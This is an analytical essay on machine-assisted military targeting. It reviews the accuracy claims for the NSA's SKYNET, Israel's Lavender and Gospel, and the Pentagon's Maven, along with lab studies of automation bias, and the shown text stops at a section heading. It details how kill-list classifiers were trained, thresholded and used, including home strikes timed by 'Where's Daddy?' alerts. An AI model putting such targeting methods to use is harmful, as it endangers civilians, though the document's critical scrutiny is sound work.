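The main source on SKYNET's accuracy is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts started with the phones of a "handful" of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. They computed 80 features for each phone and scored about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

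NSA analysts tested their methods on seven courier phones. They left out one phone, trained the model to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked how highly the omitted phone scored. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers, which was reasonable because even if Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about two.

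The table shows the false positive rate of three versions when the threshold was low enough to find half of the couriers. The last column shows how many false positives there would be at that rate among all 55 million phones.

| Version | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of the known couriers, all features** | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| **Random forest, known couriers** | 0.18% | 99,000 |
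| **Random forest, known couriers and extra phones** | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The extra phones came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The analysts kept only the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they trained a model to detect unusual travel partly on phones they had chosen for unusual travel. Some of the owners may only have been mentioned in a report about couriers.

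If couriers are rare, most flags would be wrong even at the lowest false-positive rate. If the country had 1,000 courier phones, the last version would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other phones, so about 10% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. With 100 courier phones, the share would be about 1%. The slides do not estimate the number of courier phones.

The analysts didn't have to investigate every phone above this threshold, though. They looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that the NSA already had 21 of them under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

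That is some evidence that the scores were better than random, but it does not show that the 21 were couriers. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". It is also unclear whether the analysts first removed the phones they had used for training. The agency was presumably already watching those phones, so any left in the list would have counted as successes.

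The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore belonged, according to the analysts, to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received taped messages from him, and his work required frequent contact with militants.

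Zaidan's phone may in fact have moved like a courier's, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda visits some of the same places and people. More data of the same kind might not distinguish reporters from couriers. The accusation probably did not originate with SKYNET. The slide included a number from the US government's terrorist watch list, which The Intercept took as a sign that officials had suspected him earlier. An analyst who saw both the score and the watch-list entry could easily have thought that each independently confirmed the other, although contact with militants might explain both.

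### The dispute over the test

In 2016 the website Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to assess the slides. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that if the NSA was using the same records to train and test the model, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". His criticism became famous without that condition. He also objected that there were very few known terrorists to train the model on.

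Overfitting is a serious risk with so few examples. Suppose six phones have nothing in common. For any one feature, the chance that all six are above the median or all six below it is 1 in 32, so with 80 unrelated features, the phones will match on two or three by chance, on average. A model could treat these coincidences as signs of a courier and appear perfect on the six phones.

Leaving out the seventh phone is a proper defence against this, because that phone would share each coincidence only about half the time. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that SKYNET did not appear to have been tested on new data. That is too strong for the couriers' phones, since the slides describe such a test. The objection may hold for the 100,000 other phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the analysts trained and tested on the same ones.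 If they did, the forest had already learned that these phones were not couriers', and its false positive rate on the rest of Pakistan would have been higher than the test showed.

Ball gave SC Magazine a milder assessment that fits the slides better. He called the random forest a good algorithm, but said there was too little training data, that it was unrepresentative, and that the validation was inadequate.

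Seven phones are too few for a precise estimate. The threshold that finds half of them is roughly the fourth-highest score among them. Even if the seven were independent examples, the share of all couriers above that score could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. They may not have been independent, because the slides give the number of phones, not people. If one courier carried two of the phones, leaving one out of training would still let the model learn his habits from the other.

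The false positive rate of 0.008% has the same weakness. If the test set contained 100,000 phones, as the slide's heading indicates, the rate corresponds to eight phones. A count that small varies enough by chance that the true rate could be half or double the measured one. The analysts also compared several methods on the same seven couriers, which tends to overstate the accuracy of whichever method they pick.

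The slides also give an average score for the seven missing couriers. The analysts scored each courier as one divided by the courier's rank, so second place earned a half and tenth place a tenth. Adding the extra training phones reduced the false positive rate by a factor of more than 20, but also lowered this average from about 1/10 to 1/14. The model had become better at finding the middling couriers and slightly worse at putting the best matches at the top. Even a model that averaged 1/10 could rank most of the couriers poorly, for example by placing one second, another fifth and the other five far down the list.

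### From the list to a strike

The SKYNET slides describe an experiment and call its results preliminary. They don't show that SKYNET's errors had killed thousands of innocent people, although some coverage in 2016 suggested this. Popular Science counted 3,994 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, about one for every 25 of the 99,000 phones that the second version would wrongly have flagged. The US therefore cannot have been killing everyone that version would have flagged, and many of the strikes took place before the date on the slides.

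Just Security thought it much more likely that analysts and commanders used metadata analysis as one of several sources. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he also expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". These were informed guesses, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used the scores.

Zaidan later sued the US government because he believed SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims for lack of standing. The judge accepted for the purpose of the ruling that he was on a SKYNET list, but called his inclusion on a kill list speculation. She noted that he had not alleged that the US had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list.

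The ruling addressed what Zaidan had alleged, and did not determine whether the scores ever contributed to a strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which confirms that this type of evidence was used in targeting. It remains unknown whether SKYNET's rankings ever supplied any of it.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

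The allegations about Lavender concern actual strikes. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 and had been involved in using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

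The best-known examples of what raises a score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. They come from a different source, a 2021 book on building a "target machine" that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote under a pseudonym. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name, so its examples may not match the features that Lavender used.

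The figures in the investigation have different origins.

| Claim | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| **37,000 names** | Four of the six officers | People marked as suspected militants, at the peak |
| **90% accuracy** | The officers, number not given | Correct cases in a sample of several hundred flagged people |
| **20 seconds** | One officer, B. | His own time per target |
| **A lower threshold on some days** | B. | A practice, without figures |
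| **Civil defence workers in the training data** | One source who worked with the data scientists | A practice, without figures |

According to the officers, Lavender was at first a supporting tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of its targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its general use against junior operatives. From then on, the officers said, they were expected to treat its output almost as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it.

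B. used his 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice indicated a mistake. This check could catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an edited Spanish version of the investigation, quotes B. as saying that phones passed to a son, a brother or another man accounted for most of the system's errors.

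The short review does not seem to have been forced by the length of B.'s own queue. He handled "dozens" of targets a day, and sixty of them at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. Five minutes each would have taken five hours, which is long but possible. The officers gave other reasons: the system had usually been right, and commanders did not consider junior militants worth the manpower. B. also defended the method. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. (Later experiments on how readily people defer to machines bear on whether he would have rejected many names with more time.)

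B. said that the list of 37,000 people changed size constantly depending on "where you set the bar", and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. At times the army also used a broader definition of an operative, and the system then listed civil defence staff and police officers.

Lowering the threshold admits people who resemble fighters less closely, whereas broadening the definition changes who counts as a fighter. A broader definition can also be built into the training data. The source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He pointed out that a model trained on these employees' communications would be more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits. The investigation does not give the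 number of such examples, so outsiders cannot estimate the size of the effect.

### What a 10% error in a sample establishes

The reported check sampled people whom Lavender had flagged, so the 90% figure is an estimate of precision. If the sample contained 300 people chosen at random, the margin of error from sampling was only about three or four percentage points.

Taken at face value, the figure would also make Lavender far more precise than SKYNET, even if its classifier were no better. If 10% of 37,000 flags were wrong, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of more than two million other residents, a false positive rate of about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's second version. The difference in precision would come mainly from how common the targets were in each population. Gaza had tens of thousands of suspected fighters among 2.3 million people, while al-Qaeda's couriers were presumably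 a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users.

One reason not to take the 90% accuracy figure at face value is that the investigation gives two accounts of what counted as "correct". According to one passage, the checkers measured affiliation with Hamas. According to another, the remaining 10% were people who did not belong to its military wing at all. Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed many people who were not fighters. If the checkers counted employees such as ministry clerks as correctly identified, more than 10% of the people named could have been civilians.

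The checkers could hardly interview the people on the list, so they probably consulted intercepted communications and older intelligence files, some of which may have contributed to the scores. If a file wrongly attributed a phone to a militant, both the software and the checker could have repeated the mistake.

The sample also measures precision at only one threshold and one time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the army first flagged 20,000 people with 90% precision, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were fighters. Precision for the whole list would fall to 76%, but an officer could still quote the original 90%. Precision could also fall without a change in threshold, because people in Gaza kept losing, lending and replacing their phones during the war. However, B.'s check for male voices may have removed some errors after the sample was taken.

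These figures don't show how many people were killed by mistake. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked. According to the investigation, some strikes hit a house while the intended target was elsewhere, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

The civilian share of the dead can also be much higher than 10%, because a strike can kill people other than the marked man. The officers said that the army usually attacked these men at home, after a separate program called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert that they had arrived. Two of them said it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. If 100 strikes on homes each killed the marked man and four people who were not fighters, and 90 of the marked men were fighters, then fighters would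 make up 90 of the 500 dead, or 18%. If all 100 marked men were fighters, the share would be 20%.

In this example, eliminating every classification error would barely change the proportion of civilians among the dead, because most of the civilians killed were never on the list. It would, however, spare the ten households that the army attacked by mistake, where 50 people died. Criticism of Lavender's accuracy therefore concerns largely different deaths from criticism of the decision to bomb junior fighters in their homes. The investigation attributes thousands of deaths to the program's decisions, but includes no strike-by-strike record that would separate these two groups of deaths.

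### The military's answer and the evidence since

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate targets, that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It told the Guardian that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

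Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database that combines sources could also contain scores, and the army could have a rule requiring independent examination that some units ignored or reduced to 20 seconds. But the military also said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, which directly contradicts the officers' account.

It is also hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified as "Col. Yoav", gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 obtained the footage and slides. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the tool had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He stressed that humans made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that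 Israel had software for scoring people, but it came before the war, so it cannot confirm how staff used such software afterwards.

Later work has clarified the legal and technical issues more than the facts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in April 2024 that he was deeply troubled by the reports, but offered no separate evidence for them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published that summer, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledged that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* warned that the digital tools the Israeli military used in the territory risked harming civilians. The organisation had sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no response.

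Documents the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 concern a different system, Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies objects in data from drones' sensors. They don't show how the army scored people. The officers' testimony is detailed and largely consistent, and some of it was against their own interest. Testing the 90% figure independently would require the list, the scores on a given date and the evidence the checkers used, and the army has published none of these.

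### The Gospel

Reports often confuse Lavender with the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. +972 and Local Call described the Gospel in November 2023, about four months before they described Lavender. The Gospel's existence is less disputed, because the Israeli military has written about it publicly. According to Wood and colleagues, it processes drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements, and Israel says that a human must approve every attack. Aviv Kohavi, chief of the general staff until 2023, said that a target-producing "machine" had generated 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, half of which the army attacked. Before that, the army had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

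A house could end up on a strike list through either system. The Gospel might propose it because militants seemed to be using the building, while Lavender might mark a man whom other software then linked to that address. An analyst would need evidence of what happens in the building to check the Gospel's proposal. Checking a house linked to a man Lavender had marked would mean finding out what he does, whether he still has the phone and whether he still lives there. The 90% figure refers to Lavender's judgements about people, so it doesn't show how often the Gospel was right about a building.

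The Gospel's training data was also flawed. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the system had data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not, because the army had discarded material on possible targets that analysts examined and rejected. Those cases would have been the most useful for teaching the software to avoid false positives, since they had looked suspicious enough to investigate. The institute's vice president later said he hoped the army had corrected this.

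## What targeting staff report about volume and pace

Software like the Gospel can propose more targets in a day than analysts once found in a year, and someone has to deal with each one. American staff who work with Maven have described how this changes their jobs. But the US military turned to such software because its staff already had more material than they could examine.

In 2017 analysts had more drone video than they could watch. Bateman and Manson discuss one case in which five people watched drone feeds all day, missed much of what was on them and still could not keep up with the filming. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites collect even more. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company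 Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. Without machines, much of this video and satellite imagery would have gone unreviewed.

Analysts also lost time bringing data together from separate systems for video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes relied on printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, Maven's former chief, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it. The same month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System did the work of eight or nine older systems, and that staff had moved detections between them by hand. By September the Pentagon's AI chief put the number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the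 Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). These are offhand estimates from people who promoted the software, but the problem they describe is plausible.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors. They also watched one development exercise. The corps had refined its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops find, check, prioritise and attack practice targets. These exercises began as simulations and eventually used live rounds.

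Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

The study does not define "performance", and it gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, where a mistake could kill someone and the enemy was trying to hide, while the corps attacked practice targets. The 20 may not include everyone whose work the cell needed, since at least 21 companies contributed to the software and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco set out to explain how the corps and the companies built the system, and considered its technical details inappropriate to publish. Her comparison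 is reasonable evidence of a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show that the smaller cell was as accurate.

One contractor, the MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously during development. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting had become. Better data on volume and pace probably exists.

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, the goal behind the stress exercise described earlier. At that rate, a team of 20 would have an average of 72 seconds per decision if one person handled each case, or 36 seconds each if two people had to review it.

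Choosing a target and dismissing one both count as decisions. A cell could therefore reach the goal in an hour by rejecting 990 false detections and choosing 10 targets, or by choosing all 1,000. The headline of Army Times' news report on the study, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, replaces decisions with targets and makes a future goal sound like something the system may already allow.

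### Targets proposed, processed and struck

Published figures for Maven's output mix several stages of targeting. By May 2022 the corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest". According to Kraus, the Americans chose this name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves, and each package often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

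The 267 packages were proposals, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. The count leaves out detections that American staff rejected, and it does not show how many of the proposed places contained a target or how many Ukraine attacked. The pace averaged about one package every five and a half minutes over 24 hours, but several people could work at once, so each person may have had much longer per package.

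The larger daily figures come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson interviewed for her book. In the excerpt *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, she writes that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an interview with Manson, gives the same two figures as the number of targets the system could "process". CSIS describes the second rise as a fivefold increase in "targeting speed". All three versions go back to Manson's reporting, so their agreement does not independently confirm the numbers.

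The difference in wording matters because processing a target may only mean creating a file and matching the target to a weapon, while hitting it also requires an aircraft or missile within range. Manson told Bateman that the language models in Maven do not themselves find targets in images but speed up the steps around that work, which fits "process" better than "hit".

The war against Iran provides a rough check on the official's figure of 5,000 a day. US Central Command said that it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a fifth of that figure. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which averages about 340 a day, or 7% of the official's figure. The 5,000 may still be a fair estimate of what the software could handle, since the supply of weapons and worthwhile targets also limits the number of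 strikes.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **267 in one day** | Points of interest sent to Ukraine | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| **Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day** | Targets the US could "hit" or "process" | One unnamed official, in Manson's book |
| **1,000 in 24 hours** | Targets struck in Iran | US Central Command |
| **Over 13,000 in 38 days** | Targets struck in Iran | The White House |

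Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes gives 86 seconds per strike, which is not necessarily how long staff had to check each target. Planners can prepare a deliberate target months before a war, and nobody has published how many of the first day's targets were prepared this way. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes did not have to be the result of AI. CSIS, by contrast, calls them a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That seems too strong, because an air force with enough weapons can attack a long list of prepared targets without software that finds new ones.

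Staff probably have even less time for checking as a war goes on and they exhaust the target list they prepared in peacetime. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. Staff will not have spent months vetting those new targets.

### What operators describe

An army artillery officer who worked with such a list told Manson that he was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. As potential targets appeared on his screen, he found himself agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media reports that he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. Manson concludes that the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

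Fast approval isn't always careless. If the software had marked a column of tanks on an open road, a trained officer could confirm each one at a glance and correctly accept them all. Only an independent check of the accepted targets could show whether the approvals were careless, and no such check is public.

In the corps's usual process, after one person accepts a detection, others compare it with target lists and the commander's standards before anyone approves a strike. But if they assume that the first person has studied the image, and he assumes that they will catch any mistake, a false detection can pass several people without anyone examining it.

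Probasco reports that other soldiers in the corps deliberately disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. She regards this as justified scepticism, which had grown out of a cruder early view that the software didn't work. Experience with a system can therefore make people trust it more, as it did with the artillery officer, or help them better judge when not to trust it.

Manson also tried to count how much of the work had passed to software. When she spent time with Maven's developers in 2023 and 2024, six steps in their decision cycle involved a person. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of them, and that at one the person was becoming a supervisor. People therefore still did two or three steps themselves, depending on whether the supervised step is one of the three. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

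The number of steps is a poor guide to safety unless one knows what people did at each. Software that copies coordinates from one system to another removes a chance to mistype them, but it also removes a check if the person who used to copy them noticed when a location looked wrong. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

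These accounts come from people who were willing to talk and who often had a stake in the project. Kraus suggests that military leaders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. Many of Probasco's interviewees had built or used the system and were proud of it. Selection can also make targeting look more careless than it is, because an officer who clicks "accept" three times is easier to remember than one who spends ten minutes comparing images. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking either kind of story against records.

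Testimony also lacks a control group, and nobody has published a study comparing the mistakes similar staff make on similar targets with and without Maven. The Air Force's planning experiments made this kind of comparison, but they started with targets that someone else had already identified. The operators' accounts are good evidence that rapid approval happens, but they are little help in judging how common it is or whether it produces more errors than the slower methods did.

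### Whether approval amounts to control

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing followed a strike on a school in Minab that had drawn attention to AI in targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

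None of the five was listed as representing the Pentagon or Palantir, the company that supplies the Maven Smart System. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what outside experts fear than of what targeting staff do. The notice includes the question of whether existing law is sufficient and a reference to "the erosion of meaningful human control".

The witnesses are right to distinguish approval from control. Approval is an act that software can log. A person has control only if he could realistically have decided otherwise, which requires knowing something about why the machine flagged the target, having enough time to look for contrary evidence, and being allowed to refuse. An officer with a labelled box on his screen and an "accept" button may have none of these. Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that approval could become "a mere formality"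 as people come to rely on the machine.

American officials usually say that a human will always be in the loop. Manson objects that the Defense Department's policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thinks implies something closer to supervision. This wording might permit either careful review of every target or one officer overseeing a mostly automated process.

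Military leaders also argue that the software improves judgment. According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that AI tools search huge volumes of data within seconds. He said this helps leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions too quickly for the enemy to respond. This is a real benefit if the tools discard mostly noise. But figures on speed cannot confirm that the decisions were smarter, because a targeting cell that skipped all its checks would also be faster.

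### Where the saved time goes

CSIS makes the best case for Maven as a remedy for overload, arguing that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Instead of searching several systems, an analyst can see drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one map, along with friendly forces and civilian populations. Contradictions between sources should then be easier to notice.

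In 2011 Cukor helped introduce Palantir's data platform to American forces in Afghanistan. Combining records from different sources showed that these forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. An analyst searching separate files could easily have missed the pattern, and the value of finding it had little to do with speed.

Combining data sources can also add to the staff's workload. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Each new source may suggest more targets for staff to check, even if it also helps them do the checking.

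Much depends on what an army does with the time it saves. Suppose an analyst handles six targets in a ten-hour shift. If Cukor's estimate is right, she spends 3% of the shift, or 18 minutes, on analysis. Now suppose fusion cuts the time she spends gathering data to half the shift, which leaves five hours for analysis.

| | Time for analysis | Targets per shift | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
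| **Before fusion** | 18 minutes | 6 | 3 minutes |
| **After, same number of targets** | 5 hours | 6 | 50 minutes |
| **After, ten times as many** | 5 hours | 60 | 5 minutes |
| **After, fifty times as many** | 5 hours | 300 | 1 minute |

The last two rows use the increases that the intelligence agency official described, from about 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. With ten times as many targets, the analyst still has more time for each one than she did before. At 100 targets a shift, about 17 times the original number, she has the same time for each as before. With fifty times as many, she has a third as much. Supporters and critics of fusion could therefore both be right about the same software, because the number of targets per analyst can differ between armies and from day to day.

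An army can also use the time saved to employ fewer people. If 20 staff really did produce the same output as 2,000, they had 1% as much working time per target. If Cukor's 3% also applied to the old cell, which is only a guess, its 2,000 people would have spent as much time on analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. The 20 could not match that even if the software did all their other work. Their analysis could still have been better if they had clearer information or if much of the earlier effort was duplicated.

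Staff do not always use spare time to check targets. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, although his queue would have allowed several minutes. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could instead lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where they risk killing civilians. Extra time also doesn't help if every feed contains the same outdated entry, as with the barracks that became a clinic.

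Manson told Hendrix that to settle the matter, the military would have to disclose how long staff take over each decision, how many sources they use to corroborate each target, and how they think through their choice of targets. Some of this may already be on record. People told her that these systems tag every piece of data so that an investigator can trace it through the process afterwards. If the logs also show when an officer opened and accepted each recommendation, the Pentagon could compare review times on quiet and busy days, then recheck a sample of the targets from each.

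## Experiments with people who review machine advice

Researchers have run controlled experiments on how people use machine advice. They know the right answer to every case and can change one condition at a time. They can also count how often participants accept wrong output (automation bias) and how often they reject correct output (algorithm aversion). Most participants have been students or members of the public, and none worked with real intelligence data.

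### Searching for something rare

An analyst searching drone video for missile launchers may see none for days. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects untrained observers in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a phone game and found that people are very poor at detecting items that almost never appear.

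An observer may miss a target because it looks like everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory calls the ability to tell targets from other things sensitivity, and the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion, which is the human equivalent of a classifier's threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, mostly 2% to 5% of cases, people required much more evidence (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, possibly because journals publish mainly striking results, so the true average shift may be smaller.

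The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Targeting staff seldom get such prompt feedback on, for example, whether a vehicle they passed over was a launcher, so laboratory results may exaggerate their caution.

Without feedback, people can drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time and widened a category as its members became rarer. On a quiet front, targeting staff who drifted this way would accept tractors as targets that they would have rejected a month earlier. In search tasks closer to real work, however, withholding feedback removed the excess caution but did not reliably produce this drift.

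Inattention may also play a part. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Shorter shifts might help reviewers whose minds wander, but they would do little for those who are alert and expect to find nothing.

### What false alarms do to attention

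Software that raises many alarms causes a different problem. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students use a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials.

The students were split into four groups of eight. One group had no help, and the other three heard a voice alarm. One group's alarm was always right. Another's caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The third's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

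| Alarm | Time to report a failure | True alarms accepted | Alarm's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.82 seconds | – | – |
| **Always right** | 0.42 seconds | 96% | – |
| **Many false alarms** | 1.91 seconds | 93% | 35% |
| **Many misses** | 0.88 seconds | 100% | 5% |

Students whose alarm often sounded for no reason took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alarm. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but apparently they checked the gauge again first. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. In extreme cases people disregard the alarms altogether, much as the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven.

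These students also had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, because the alarm never missed a failure. Yet they controlled the joystick worse during silent periods than students without an alarm did, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system, while a missed failure may go unnoticed. The same could happen with targeting software, since an analyst can see that the software has drawn a box around a cloud but may not notice a launcher that it missed.

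The students did fairly well as reviewers. They rejected 65% of the false alarms and 7% of the true ones, closer to the strict reviewers in the earlier calculations than to the lenient ones. But unlike an officer who has to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group, they could settle every case by reading the gauge. The screen also flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right.

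Several earlier experiments used simulated drones. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, participants flew a drone, searched the ground below and monitored the aircraft's systems. They had no alarm, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. Eye tracking indicated that frequent false alarms drew their gaze to the system gauges and away from their other work.

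Dixon and colleagues also summarise a simulation in which the unreliable aid helped participants search for targets, which is closer to what Maven does. False alarms disrupted the participants' other tasks at least as much as misses did. Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects when people supervised several drones at once. For someone watching four video feeds, each alarm that needs checking takes attention away from the other three. But the statistical evidence from the early flights was weak, partly because participants typically encountered only two or three errors of the main type.

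### What long runs of correct output do

People can also miss errors when software is nearly always right, because a long run of correct answers leads them to see checking as a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

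The experiments on rare targets suggest another reason reviewers might accept wrong flags. If 90% of a system's flags are right, as Israeli officers said of Lavender, the rare items the reviewer is looking for are the 10% that are wrong. By analogy with the baggage task, reviewers would demand too much evidence before calling a flag wrong, and would demand more as the software improved. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments tested it with targeting recommendations.

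More accurate software can be safer even if it makes people check less well. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of the mistakes when half of the flags are wrong, but only 20% when one flag in twenty is wrong. Out of 1,000 flags, 175 mistakes would get past them in the first case and 40 in the second. But if the army responded to the improvement by processing five times as many flags, 200 mistakes would get through, more than the 175 with the less accurate software.

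### Random advice about whom to attack

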